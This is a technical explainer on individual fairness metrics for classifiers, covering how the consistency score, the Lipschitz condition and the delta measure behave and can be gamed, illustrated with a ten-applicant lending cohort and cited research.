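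Neither form is plainly better. Suppose a lender gives each applicant in the cohort a soft score of one tenth of the credit score, from 0.1 to 1.0. With k = 2, applicants 2 to 9 are each exactly halfway between their neighbours, so their gaps to the mean are 0 and the consistency score is 0.97. With separate gaps, each of them differs from both neighbours by 0.1, and the score is 0.89. The lower score comes from a steady increase in the soft scores, which few people would call inconsistent. But the form based on the mean would also give a gap of 0 to the person between neighbours at 0 and 1, where something has clearly gone wrong. The same paper on graph models reports that Waller and colleagues (2025) worry about this kind of averaging. Two papers can therefore report different consistency scores for the same soft scores and neighbours.

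### Features, scaling and the protected attribute

Real records have many features, and their units affect who counts as a neighbour. Suppose one applicant earns $40,000 and has worked for two years, a second earns $40,100 and has worked for 30, and a third earns $41,000 and has worked for two. In raw units, the second applicant is about 104 away from the first and the third is 1,000 away, so the second counts as more similar despite having worked 28 years longer. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation (say $20,000 and eight years) changes the distances to 3.5 and 0.05, which makes the third applicant the nearer one. Lahoti and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both rescale features to unit variance in this way, but the AIF360 function uses the features as the user supplies them.

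Categories such as occupation have no natural distance between them. Lahoti and colleagues use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones and turns the 20 features of German credit into 67 columns. If the analyst then scales each column to unit variance, rare categories strongly affect the distance between people. Two people who differ on a column that is 1 for half the people are two units apart, because its standard deviation is 0.5. For a column that is 1 for only 1% of people, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the gap is about ten units. An unusual loan purpose could therefore outweigh everything else in an applicant's record.

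*Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020) avoids this with Gower's similarity, which scores each feature between 0 and 1 and averages the results. A categorical feature scores 1 if two people share the same category and 0 if they don't. A numeric feature scores 1 minus the fraction of its range that separates the two people. Suppose two applicants have the same type of housing, want loans for different purposes and have incomes $10,000 apart in data with a range of $100,000. Their similarity is (1 + 0 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. Extreme values remain a weakness, since one very high income would widen the range and make all the other incomes look alike.

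The analyst must also decide whether to include the protected attribute in the distance. Lahoti and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues leave it out. The AIF360 function uses every feature, so the user must remove the attribute first. In the cohort, including it can make Group cut-offs score higher than One cut-off. If the group label counts so heavily that everyone's two neighbours come from their own group, the consistency of Group cut-offs rises from 0.45 to between 0.65 and 0.75, because the lender no longer compares applicant 8 with applicant 7. The consistency of One cut-off falls from 0.9 to between 0.70 and 0.75.

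These are ranges because of ties. Within the unprotected group, applicants 10 and 6 are equally far from applicant 8, and the software has to pick one as the second neighbour. Either rule can score higher, depending on how the software breaks such ties.

### Who is in the neighbourhood

Some software, such as AIF360, counts people as their own neighbours. It builds its search index from the dataset and then looks up the same people in it, so each person's closest match is normally that person, at distance zero, and the code doesn't remove this match. With the default setting of five neighbours, it compares each person's label with the average of that label and four others. This shrinks every gap to four fifths of what it would be with the four others alone, so no set of yes-or-no decisions can score below 0.2. With a setting of one neighbour, every classifier would score 1, provided no two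 people have identical records.

This code counts each applicant as one of their own neighbours, so a user would have to ask for three neighbours to compare each applicant in the cohort with two other people. Even then, the scores would be too high, with One cut-off at 0.93 instead of 0.9, Group cut-offs at 0.63 instead of 0.45, and Least qualified added at 0.83 instead of 0.75.

fairdo also has a default of five, but it asks for six neighbours and drops the first. This normally leaves five other people. When two records are identical, however, the first match may be the duplicate, and the person then stays in the list.

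The score also depends on which records are searched for neighbours. Zemel and colleagues searched the full set of examples to get "the most accurate estimate" of each person's neighbours, and Zhao and colleagues followed them. The example in AIF360's *Getting Started* guide searches only the test set. If a fifth of the German credit records are in the test set, someone's fifth-nearest neighbour there will be, on average, about the 25th-nearest in the full data. The people compared are therefore less alike, which will usually lower the score.

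Searching the full data has a drawback too, because most of the neighbours will be people whose records were used to train the model. If the model has partly memorised their outcomes, its predictions for them will be unusually accurate, and the score will compare those predictions with its predictions for new applicants.

### The number of neighbours

Zemel and colleagues leave k open, and later researchers have chosen very different values. The paper on graph models uses 5, and Lahoti and colleagues use 10. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses 100 for a closely related measure, which counts how often neighbours get identical predictions. A hundred neighbours would be a tenth of the German credit dataset.

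The cohort shows how much k can matter when the decisions stay the same:

| Rule | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Group cut-offs | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Refuse everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least qualified added | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

As the number of neighbours, k, increases, the scores of One cut-off and Least qualified added fall, while the score of Group cut-offs rises and then falls. At k = 9, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, so the score depends only on how many people the lender approves, not on how similar they are. Approving four of the ten people gives the same score as approving six.

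In a large dataset, the score at this extreme is about 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive predictions. For a classifier that assigns positive predictions at random, the same formula gives the expected score at any k. A model for Heritage Health that predicted a hospital stay for a random 5% of patients would therefore have a consistency of about 0.9.

*Individual Fairness under Uncertainty* (2023) reports an experiment on the choice of k, using a different measure of individual fairness based on rankings. The experiment used survival models, which predict the time until an event such as a new offence. The researchers tried seven values of k from 4 to 50 on four datasets, including COMPAS, and kept the other training settings fixed. Measured fairness improved as k grew. Two of the three measures of predictive performance hardly changed or improved until k reached 10 to 20, depending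 on the dataset. The third, the Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities, became slightly worse.

However, k affected both the training of these models and the measurement of their fairness, so a higher consistency score could reflect a fairer model or an easier test. Researchers can isolate k's direct effect on the score by fixing a model's predictions and recomputing the score for several values of k, which requires no retraining.

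## What the consistency score shows about individual fairness

Zemel and colleagues designed the consistency score to measure individual fairness, the similar treatment of similar people. Dwork and colleagues had already turned that principle into a mathematical condition. Their condition is much stricter, and a classifier with a perfect consistency score can still fail it badly.

### The Lipschitz condition

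For every pair of people x and y, the condition requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities the classifier assigns to the possible outcomes for x. D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are, d measures how different the people are for the purposes of the task, and L is a constant, usually 1. Mathematicians call a function that obeys such a limit Lipschitz. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

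*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom has a less wealthy family. If wealth should not count, the distance between them is tiny, say 0.01. A model that gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7 violates the condition, because the chances differ by 0.2, which is more than 0.01.

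In the cohort of ten, suppose one point of credit score counts as a distance of 0.1. *One cut-off* approves applicant 7 and refuses applicant 6, so their chances of approval differ by 1, which is ten times the distance between them. Every hard cut-off breaks the condition in this way when there are people just above and just below it. To satisfy the condition, the lender could give each applicant a chance of approval equal to one tenth of their credit score, from 0.1 to 1.0, and draw lots. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan (2018), who found the same problem with the legal maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which would forbid a minimum driving age if taken strictly.

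*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* turns the condition into a measurement by dividing each pair's difference in predictions by the distance between them. The largest ratio is the smallest L that satisfies the condition. In the cohort, it is 10 for every rule except *Refuse everyone*, where it is 0. Because the measure depends only on the pair with the largest ratio, it cannot separate *One cut-off* from *Group cut-offs*, whose consistency scores are 0.9 and 0.45.

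For stability, the graph-models paper uses the 99th percentile of the ratios instead of the maximum. This ignores the worst 1% of pairs, or 4,995 of the 499,500 pairs in German credit. Any five people appear in only 4,985 pairs, so a model could treat five people arbitrarily and still pass.

The consistency score averages over each person's neighbours and uses distance only to choose them. Suppose six applicants have a credit score of 7 and six have a score of 6. With k = 5, each person's neighbours are the five others with the same score. If the lender approves all the 7s and refuses all the 6s, the consistency score is 1, even though the Lipschitz condition fails by the same factor of ten as before. The score can also be too strict. Someone with a very unusual record still has k nearest neighbours, and a prediction that differs from theirs lowers the score however little they have in common.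 The Lipschitz condition, by contrast, allows different treatment for people who are far apart.

### From pairs to averages

Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, prove that the condition limits each person's gap. Their measure is a close relative of the consistency score. It compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a fixed distance τ, and closer people get more weight. (In their main experiments the weights hardly vary. A person at the edge of the radius counts for about 97.5% as much as one at distance zero.)

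Suppose the Lipschitz condition holds, with constant c, for every pair of people within τ of each other. Each neighbour's prediction then differs from the person's own by at most cτ. The average of the neighbours' predictions can't be further from the person's own than the furthest of them, so the person's gap is also at most cτ. With c = 1 and τ = 0.1, no gap exceeds 0.1. The same bound holds for k nearest neighbours if τ is the distance to the furthest one. Under the lottery in the cohort, with k = 2, applicant 10's furthest neighbour is 0.2 away and the gap is 0.15.

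A small gap between a person's score and the mean of their neighbours' scores does not guarantee that the person is treated like each neighbour. One reason is that soft scores above and below the person's own can cancel in the mean. In one of Zhao and Ng's examples, a person's score differs from those of two neighbours by 0.3 and 0.4, but the gap is only 0.05. Hard decisions cannot cancel in this way, but averaging still dilutes the differences. If a refused applicant has five neighbours and one was approved, the gap is 0.2, although the two decisions differ by 1.

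Fixing a radius creates another problem because some people have nobody within it. Zhao and Ng include each person in their own average, so someone with no neighbours always has a gap of zero. Only 1.5% of people in their Adult test data had no neighbours, but a quarter of those in WHAS, a small survival dataset, had none. They warn against counting these people as fairly treated and report their share separately. Using k nearest neighbours gives everyone neighbours, although they may be far away.

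The result also depends on who else is in the data. If two more applicants with a credit score of 6.5 joined the cohort, *One cut-off* would refuse both, and they would become the two nearest neighbours of applicants 7 and 6. Applicant 7's gap would rise from 0.5 to 1 and applicant 6's would fall from 0.5 to 0, though neither decision would change. Zhao and Ng suggest using a fixed reference population to judge new cases one at a time. They also found that the radius affects the result. When they widened it on Adult from the closest 5% of pairs to the closest 25%, the average gap rose by 47%.

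### Training a model to be consistent

Zhao and Ng also used the gap in training, adding a penalty for squared gaps to the training objective of a small neural network on Adult. They compared this with a penalty on the difference between each pair of neighbours, and with earlier methods such as SenSR and SenSeI, which train a model to resist changes in sensitive features. They chose the strength of the penalties so that about as many people had a gap above 0.005 as under SenSeI. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rates for people with a positive outcome and people with a negative outcome.

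| Method | Balanced accuracy | Share of people with a gap above 0.005 | Share with a gap above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 0.767 | 50.0% | 67.4% |
| SenSeI | 0.710 | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| Penalty on pairs | 0.735 | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Penalty on gaps, averaging probabilities | 0.737 | 18.1% | 32.6% |
| Penalty on gaps, averaging log-odds | 0.735 | 17.7% | 32.0% |

Both kinds of penalty clearly beat SenSeI. Penalising pairs and penalising gaps performed almost equally well, with balanced accuracies that differ by at most 0.002 on a single split of the data. Zhao and Ng do not claim that their method always wins, and on some other datasets the pairwise penalty produced smaller gaps but reduced predictive performance more.

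They also checked whether smaller gaps came with smaller differences between pairs. With the strongest penalty on Adult, the average difference between neighbouring pairs fell by 25%, from 0.262 to 0.197, so cancellation does not explain all of the improvement. The average gap fell much more, by 81%. Part of this discrepancy may be due to cancellation, and part to the pairwise average giving more weight to people with many neighbours. A model trained to reduce gaps appears to improve much more when it is evaluated by the gap than by pairwise differences.

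The loss in ranking accuracy varied by dataset. On COMPAS, the strongest penalty cut pairwise differences by 68%, but the probability that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 0.67 to 0.62 (guessing would give 0.5). On Adult, the equivalent probability barely changed.

### People hidden in the average

With k = 5, a consistency score of 0.9 for 100 people can mean very different things. Fifty people could each have one neighbour with a different decision, which is normal near a decision boundary. Or ten people at the edge of the data, who are not among anyone else's five nearest neighbours, could each have received the opposite decision from all five of their own.

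Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) criticise this averaging in *Beyond Consistency* and propose measures that keep track of individuals. Zhao and Ng describe and apply two of them, both based on each person's own consistency, which for hard decisions is the share of the k neighbours who got the same decision. The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose consistency reaches a threshold δ, such as 0.5. It gives 1.0 in the first case above and 0.9 in the second. Balanced Conditioned Consistency adds up the consistency of those who reach the threshold and divides by the total number of people, so anyone below the threshold counts as zero. It gives 0.9 in both cases, because the only people below the threshold, the ten in the second case, already had a consistency of zero.

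In the cohort, with k = 2 and δ = 0.5, the proportional score is 0.6 for *Group cut-offs*, because applicants 8, 7, 6 and 5 are each classified differently from both their neighbours. The other three rules score 1.0. This overstates the consistency of *Least qualified added*, whose score drops to 0.5 if δ is 0.75.

Without a penalty, Zhao and Ng's network had an average consistency of 0.893 on Adult with k = 5, and a proportional score of 0.914. The other 8.6% of the test set, about 800 people, received a prediction that differed from that of most of their neighbours. The strongest penalty roughly halved that number.

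As k rose from 5 to 10 to 15, average consistency fell from 0.893 to 0.876 to 0.866, but the proportional score rose from 0.914 to 0.921 and then fell to 0.903. A person passes the threshold if at least half of their neighbours have the same outcome, and an exact half is possible with ten neighbours but not with five or fifteen.

Identifying badly treated people is harder than counting them. Zhao and Ng ranked people by their own measure, which uses predicted probabilities, and by the inconsistency of the hard decisions. For the model without a penalty, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.26 on Adult and slightly below zero on COMPAS. They attribute this weak agreement to thresholds, which can give different decisions to people with nearly equal probabilities or the same decision to people with very different ones.

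The two measures also compare each person with a different set of neighbours. One person in the Adult dataset had a predicted probability of 0.04 and a different decision from all five nearest neighbours, yet had one of the smallest gaps in the test set. If the threshold was the usual 0.5, those neighbours' probabilities were at least 0.46 higher. The gap must have been small because many other people within Zhao and Ng's radius had low probabilities. Someone complaining of unequal treatment could therefore have a strong case under one measure and none under the other.

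Neither measure shows whether a person was treated better or worse than their neighbours. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that a measure of individual fairness needs to show this, for example by ranking approval above refusal. They also want every failure of fairness to be shown by finite evidence, and they set out ways to compare classifiers when none is perfectly fair, as is usual. An analyst can use the consistency score to rank imperfect classifiers, and a person's record together with those of k neighbours is finite evidence. But the score can't show whether the person was treated better or worse, because its formula takes the absolute value of the difference.

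Of the total gap of 5.5 under *Group cut-offs*, 3.0 comes from approved applicants, who did better than their neighbours, and 2.5 from refused applicants 8, 6 and 4, who did worse. These three applicants all belong to the unprotected group. Ben-David and colleagues likewise adapt individual scores to show how harm is spread across subgroups. They also keep the evidence for each person, which could support an appeal or a legal claim.

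### Choosing a similarity measure

Dwork and colleagues' condition and the consistency score both depend on how similarity between people is measured. In Dwork and colleagues' condition, the distance d is an input that depends on the task. The consistency score usually takes a standard distance over whatever features the dataset contains, but papers differ on which one. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) defines the neighbours by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on each feature, while the graph-models paper uses Euclidean distance. The two can rank neighbours differently. If applicant A differs from applicant C by 3 on each of two features, and applicant B differs from C by 5 on one feature and 0 on the other, A is nearer to C by Euclidean distance (4.2 against 5), but B is nearer by Manhattan distance (5 against 6).

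Fleisher mainly argues that no formula can settle which differences should count, because that is a moral question. He describes two universities whose models both take race into account. One model has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each model satisfies the Lipschitz condition under a suitable distance. Only a prior judgement about fairness can distinguish them, so he concludes that the condition cannot define fairness. A consistency score that leaves race out of the distance cannot reflect the second university's view, since it would put those two applicants 150 points apart.

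Some researchers try to learn the distance from people's judgements about who is similar. Averaging many judgements removes random error, but Fleisher objects that it does not remove a bias most of the judges share. The fairness test would then contain the same bias. He recommends pairing this approach with group measures, which can reveal patterns that appear only in the aggregate.

His most radical objection is that for some tasks no correct distance exists. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If being undecided means the two are equally far from an ideal student, then Bridget is as far away as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is now. But the retake moved Claire closer, so both cannot be true.

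This argument is weaker as a practical objection than as a theoretical one. A committee could assign slightly different distances despite its indecision, and the condition would then permit only slightly different chances of admission. The false precision would then do little harm, though it could do more where the competing values imply very different distances.

Whether a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition also depends on the units of distance. If one point of credit score counts as 1 instead of 0.1, all four rules in the cohort satisfy it, because any two applicants are at least 1 apart and their chances cannot differ by more than 1. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2022) proves more generally that every classifier satisfies the condition if the features identify everyone uniquely and any two different people count as 1 apart. If everyone counts as identical, only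 a constant classifier does. Changing the units does not affect the consistency score, since multiplying every distance by ten leaves the nearest neighbours the same, but changing the features can.

### Consistent and still unfair

Even with the right distance, treating similar people similarly can be unfair. *Refuse everyone* has a consistency score of 1, yet Fleisher argues that capable college applicants could rightly complain if an admissions system rejected everybody. In his second case, the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount without justification. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the tool still treats similar people similarly.

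One could reply that these cases are wrong in some other way, perhaps unjust, but not unfair. Fleisher doubts that the concepts are so distinct, and adds that a rejected applicant who called the system unfair would not seem to be misusing the word. The dispute matters little to someone choosing a classifier, because the condition would permit the decision whether it is called unfair or wrong in some other way.

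Räz goes further and shows that someone can use the same freedom to target a group. They start with fair scores that satisfy the condition and change them without increasing the difference between any two people's scores, so the new scores must satisfy it too.

In the cohort, a small shift in the scores can raise discrimination without changing consistency. If each applicant's soft score is one tenth of their credit score, approving everyone at 0.7 or above reproduces *One cut-off*. Subtracting 0.1 from every soft score while keeping the threshold changes only one decision. Applicant 7, the only member of the protected group who would repay, drops to 0.6 and is rejected. The consistency score stays at 0.97 for the soft scores and 0.9 for the hard decisions, while the discrimination score rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

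A subtler manipulation, which Räz calls folding, reverses the order of the scores within a chosen interval and lowers all the scores above it so that no gap opens between them. Suppose the scores of applicants 1, 2 and 3, who all belong to the protected group, are folded, and every score is then raised slightly to avoid negative values. Applicants 1 to 5 now score 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the scores keep rising by 0.1 per applicant to 0.7 for applicant 10. A lender who approves everyone at 0.2 or above would now accept applicant 1 and refuse applicants 2, 3 and 4.

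Applicants one point apart still differ by exactly 0.1, and no other difference has grown. After the fold, the consistency score stays at 0.89 if it uses the gap to each neighbour separately, and falls from 0.97 to 0.96 if it uses the gap to the neighbours' mean. The fold resembles an employer picking unqualified candidates and expecting them to fail. Dwork and colleagues proposed their condition partly because group parity allows employers to do that.

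Räz acknowledges that such attacks have limits. They work best when the groups are concentrated at different scores. If members of both groups had a credit score of 7, the shift would hurt both, and a lender who wanted to protect one group would gain less from it. Requiring the order of the scores to be preserved would rule out folding but not the shift, which keeps the order. Group measures would catch some of the attacks. In the cohort, accuracy also helps to detect the shift, because the shift leads the lender to refuse a customer who would have repaid.

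### What defenders can answer

Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement, and they never expected to derive it from mathematics. Where nobody knows the true distance, they wanted to use the best approximation that society can agree on. On this view, the dependence on moral judgement is an advantage, because a regulator that has to publish a distance has to say which differences between people it considers relevant. Fleisher agrees in part, granting that once people have made those judgements, a distance can usefully collect them, and people can then use the condition to find decisions that contradict them.

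He also accepts that clear violations are evidence of unfairness, and that passing the test is some evidence of fairness, though other findings can outweigh it. He wants researchers to routinely use individual and group measures together, and credits Zemel and colleagues with giving the two equal importance. The graph-models paper keeps the consistency score because it is simple, but stresses that users need to understand its pitfalls.

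This defence works better for a distance that somebody has chosen and justified than for the consistency score in its usual form. When an analyst runs a library function on raw features with the default settings, those settings determine who counts as similar, and nobody has had to justify them. Some software makes the choice explicit. According to its description on PyPI, the Python package index, the Individual Consistency eXplorer has a dashboard where users define how to measure the distance between values of each attribute. They can then compute five measures of consistency and compare any individual's record and decision with those of the most similar people.

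## How delta combines accuracy and discrimination

Zemel and colleagues introduced delta, which is accuracy minus the discrimination score, to choose among trained models. Training does not set the weights A_y and A_z on two of LFR's penalties, so the researchers tried five values of A_y and six of A_z. They compared the models from all 30 combinations on validation data, a part of the dataset not used in training, and then evaluated the chosen model on the test data.

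They chose the model in two ways and reported both. The first was to take the model with the lowest discrimination score, because fairness was the main aim. However, a constant classifier always has a discrimination score of 0, so no useful model can beat it on that criterion. The second was to take the model with the highest delta, which also rewards accuracy.

The cohort of ten gives these values:

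| Rule | Accuracy | Discrimination score | Delta | Consistency (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Group cut-offs | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Refuse everyone | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Least qualified added | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

*One cut-off* makes no mistakes but has the same delta as *Refuse everyone*. It classifies four more applicants correctly, which raises its accuracy by 0.4, but subtracting its discrimination score of 0.4 cancels that gain. *Least qualified added* ties for the highest delta even though it lends to the two weakest applicants in the cohort. Delta does not include consistency, so a model chosen by delta may treat similar people very differently.

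Delta reaches its maximum of 1 only if every prediction is right and both groups have the same base rate. If the base rates differ, a perfectly accurate classifier has a delta of 1 minus the gap between them. For German credit, that delta is 0.851.

Soft scores and hard decisions give different deltas because both accuracy and discrimination depend on which is used. If each applicant's soft score is one tenth of their credit score, the cohort's accuracy is 0.73 by the 2013 formula and its discrimination score is 0.38, so delta is 0.35. Approving everyone with a soft score of 0.7 or more gives *One cut-off*, which has a delta of 0.6. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 gives a delta of 0.4. A published delta is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated from soft scores or hard decisions.

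### One point of accuracy for one point of discrimination

Delta is accuracy minus discrimination, so a rise of 0.01 in accuracy exactly offsets a rise of 0.01 in discrimination. This equal weighting isn't neutral, because accuracy is a share of everyone, while the discrimination score compares shares of each group.

A group that makes up a share w of N people has wN members, so changing the decision for one of them changes the group's approval rate by 1/(wN) and accuracy by at most 1/N. Since w is less than 1, 1/(wN) is larger than 1/N. A change that narrows the gap between the groups therefore lowers discrimination by more than it can lower accuracy, so delta rises even if the new decision is wrong.

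In the German credit data, for example, changing one decision about a person aged 25 or under changes that group's approval rate by 1/190, or about 0.0053, and accuracy by 0.001. Narrowing the approval gap by one young applicant therefore raises delta by more than five errors lower it.

Closing the whole gap takes many such changes. Let w now be the share of the smaller group and D the discrimination score. If the smaller group has the lower approval rate, the lender approves a further fraction D of its members. If it has the higher rate, the lender refuses a fraction D of them instead. Either way the gap disappears, and accuracy falls by at most wD, which happens when every changed decision was right before. So

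rise in delta ≥ D − wD = (1 − w)D

up to rounding, because the lender can only change whole decisions. With soft scores there is no rounding, since a score can move by any amount.

A perfect classifier on German credit would approve 110 of the 190 younger people and 590 of the 810 older ones. If the bank also approved any 28 of the 80 younger people who are bad risks, accuracy would fall to 0.972, the discrimination score would fall from 0.149 to 0.002, and delta would rise from 0.851 to 0.970. The bank could instead close the gap in approval rates by refusing 121 older people who are good risks, and even that would raise delta, to about 0.879.

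A rule that maximises delta therefore has no discrimination beyond rounding, as long as it is allowed to use group membership. If a larger gap remained, changing one more decision would increase delta. In German credit, this limits the rule's discrimination score to about 0.003. By the same reasoning, a lender who knew every outcome in advance could reach a delta of at most 1 minus w times the gap in base rates. This maximum is 0.972 for German credit, apart from rounding, and 0.8 for the cohort.

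*Least qualified added* reaches this ceiling. It starts from *One cut-off* and approves two more protected applicants, both of whom will default. Accuracy falls by 0.2, discrimination falls by 0.4, and delta rises by 0.2, which equals (1 − w)D with w = 0.5 and D = 0.4. Approving any two of the four defaulters in the protected group would give the same delta. A lender could also close the gap without knowing who will default. Tossing a coin for each protected applicant that *One cut-off* refuses would bring the group's approval rate to 0.6 on average, the same as the other group's. Approving protected applicants who are expected to default lowers accuracy, but it raises delta because closing the gap lowers discrimination by more.

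### Better ways to close the gap

Arbitrary changes are enough to raise delta, but usually not to maximise it. When outcomes are uncertain, approving someone with a 45% chance of repaying reduces expected accuracy less than approving someone with a 5% chance. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) study how to trade a measure of error against a measure of fairness at a fixed rate, λ. They prove that, if the classifier may use group membership, the best rule approves everyone whose probability of a positive outcome exceeds a threshold set separately for each group. *Group cut-offs* has this form. It beats *Least qualified added* whenever applicant 5 is more likely to repay than applicants 1 and 2, but in the cohort all three are certain to default, so the two rules tie.

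LFR itself uses group membership, because it weights features differently for each group when it measures how close a person is to a prototype. Zemel and colleagues defend this by arguing that different qualities may predict success in different communities, such as economics grades in one and sport in another.

A lender without access to the group label can do less to close the gap. If it approves everyone above a single cut-off, the highest delta it can reach in the cohort is 0.6, either by approving the top four applicants or by approving nobody. Every other cut-off gives a lower delta, and approving everybody gives 0.4.

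But a rule can act on group membership without using it as an input. Menon and Williamson show that when group membership is unavailable, the best rule adjusts the threshold for each person according to how strongly their other features indicate their group. In the cohort, everyone with a credit score of 3 or less belongs to the protected group. A lender could therefore write *Least qualified added* as "approve scores of 7 and above, and scores of 2 and below". This rule doesn't mention groups, but the only reason to approve the low scores is that those applicants belong to the protected group.

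### The constant-classifier benchmark

A constant classifier's delta equals its accuracy, so the best one has a delta equal to the majority share, m. Another classifier with accuracy a and discrimination score D has a higher delta only if

a − m > D

A classifier has a higher delta than one that gives everyone the majority outcome only if its gain in accuracy over the majority share exceeds its discrimination score. *One cut-off* gains 0.4 and has a discrimination score of 0.4, so it only ties. On Adult, where about 75.2% of people have the majority outcome, a classifier with an accuracy of 84% needs a discrimination score below 0.088.

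In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) use the term "trivial accuracy" for the majority share, a notion they take from Cummings and colleagues (2019). They describe it as a very low minimum that any correctly trained classifier should exceed, and they call classifiers that exceed it non-trivial. Delta is a stricter test, because a non-trivial classifier can still have a lower delta than a constant classifier if its discrimination score is larger than its gain in accuracy.

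A perfect classifier can have a lower delta than one that makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65, 20% of these older patients will be admitted next year, and none of the younger patients will. A model that predicts every admission correctly has an accuracy of 1 and a discrimination score of 0.2, so its delta is 0.8. A model that predicts no admissions is right about 90% of the patients and has a delta of 0.9, so an analyst who chose by delta would choose this model even though it identifies nobody who will be admitted. In general, this happens when the gap in base rates between the two groups is larger than the share of people with the less common outcome.

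Soft scores do not make a constant classifier more accurate. If everyone gets the same score c, accuracy is a straight-line function of c, so it is always highest when c is 0 or 1. In German credit, a constant score of 0.7 gives an accuracy of 0.58, while approving everyone gives 0.70. The 0.58 is therefore too easy a benchmark for a soft-scored model.

Pinzón and colleagues mainly study equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people with a positive outcome. They prove that for some populations no classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and also exceed the trivial accuracy. One of their examples has two groups of equal size, and the probability of a positive outcome depends on the group and on one other feature:

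| Group | Other feature | Share of everyone | Probability of a positive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3/8 | 0.45 |
| A | 1 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 2/8 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 2/8 | 0.80 |

Predicting a positive outcome for everybody is right 65% of the time. The most accurate rule predicts a negative outcome for the people in the top row, which raises accuracy to 68.75%. But it predicts a positive outcome for a quarter of group A and all of group B, so its discrimination score is 0.75 and its delta is about −0.06. Predicting a positive outcome for everybody has a delta of 0.65.

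No other rule does better than 0.65 in this population. Removing discrimination requires giving negative predictions to equal shares of both groups, but everyone in group B is more likely than not to have a positive outcome. Each negative prediction in group B therefore lowers accuracy by more than a matching one in group A raises it.

This cannot happen when each group contains some people who are more likely than not to have a positive outcome and some who are more likely than not to have a negative one. Pinzón and colleagues prove that under this condition equal opportunity is compatible with non-trivial accuracy. A similar construction works for delta. If the best constant classifier refuses everyone, the lender can instead approve the same small share of each group, chosen from the people who will probably repay. Accuracy rises and the discrimination score stays at 0. In the cohort,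 approving only applicants 10 and 7 raises delta from 0.6 to 0.8. To do this, the lender needs to know each applicant's group or have a good proxy for it.

### Changing the exchange rate

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, make the exchange rate explicit by adding a weight, t:

weighted delta = accuracy − t × discrimination score

With t = 1 this is the original delta, and with t = 0 it is accuracy alone. They tested weights from 0 to 3 because different users may want different trade-offs, and they advise anyone applying such methods to tune the model for the trade-off that matters to them.

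The weight t determines whether the ideal rule must have no discrimination. Changing one decision in the smaller group now lowers the discrimination penalty by t/(wN), where w is that group's share of the population, and still reduces accuracy by at most 1/N. Closing the gap therefore always raises weighted delta when t is greater than w. Since w is at most 0.5, the ideal rule has no discrimination for any weight above 0.5. In the cohort, w is 0.5 and *One cut-off* has a weighted delta of 1 − 0.4t, which is higher than that of *Group cut-offs* when t is below 0.5 and lower when t is above 0.5. In German credit, the perfect classifier keeps its lead only if t is below about 0.19. An analyst who wants to allow some difference between the groups, perhaps because their base rates really differ, needs a weight well below 1.

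A constant classifier, which serves as the benchmark, has a delta equal to the majority share m whatever the weight t. A classifier with accuracy a and discrimination score D therefore beats it if t is less than (a − m)/D. For a classifier on Adult with an accuracy of 84% and a discrimination score of 0.18, this break-even weight is about 0.49.

Edwards and Storkey found that their results often depended little on the weight t, with sudden steps where a different kind of model had the highest score. One would expect this when choosing from a fixed pool, because each model's weighted delta falls along a straight line as t rises. The line's steepness is the model's discrimination score, and the choice changes only where two lines cross. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.85 and a discrimination score of 0.15 beats one with 0.80 and 0.05 until t reaches 0.5.

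Menon and Williamson propose estimating the probability of a positive outcome once, along with the probability of belonging to the protected group if group labels are unavailable. Changing the exchange rate then only moves the thresholds, so a developer can try different weights without retraining the model.

### Several protected attributes

The original delta covers one protected attribute. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, extend it to two by subtracting the average of the two discrimination scores:

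delta = accuracy − (discrimination score for race + discrimination score for gender)/2

On hospital records of patients with diabetes, a neural network with no protection against discrimination had an accuracy of 0.6286 and discrimination scores of 0.0418 for race and 0.0458 for gender. The average of the two scores is 0.0438, and subtracting it from the accuracy gives the published delta of 0.5848.

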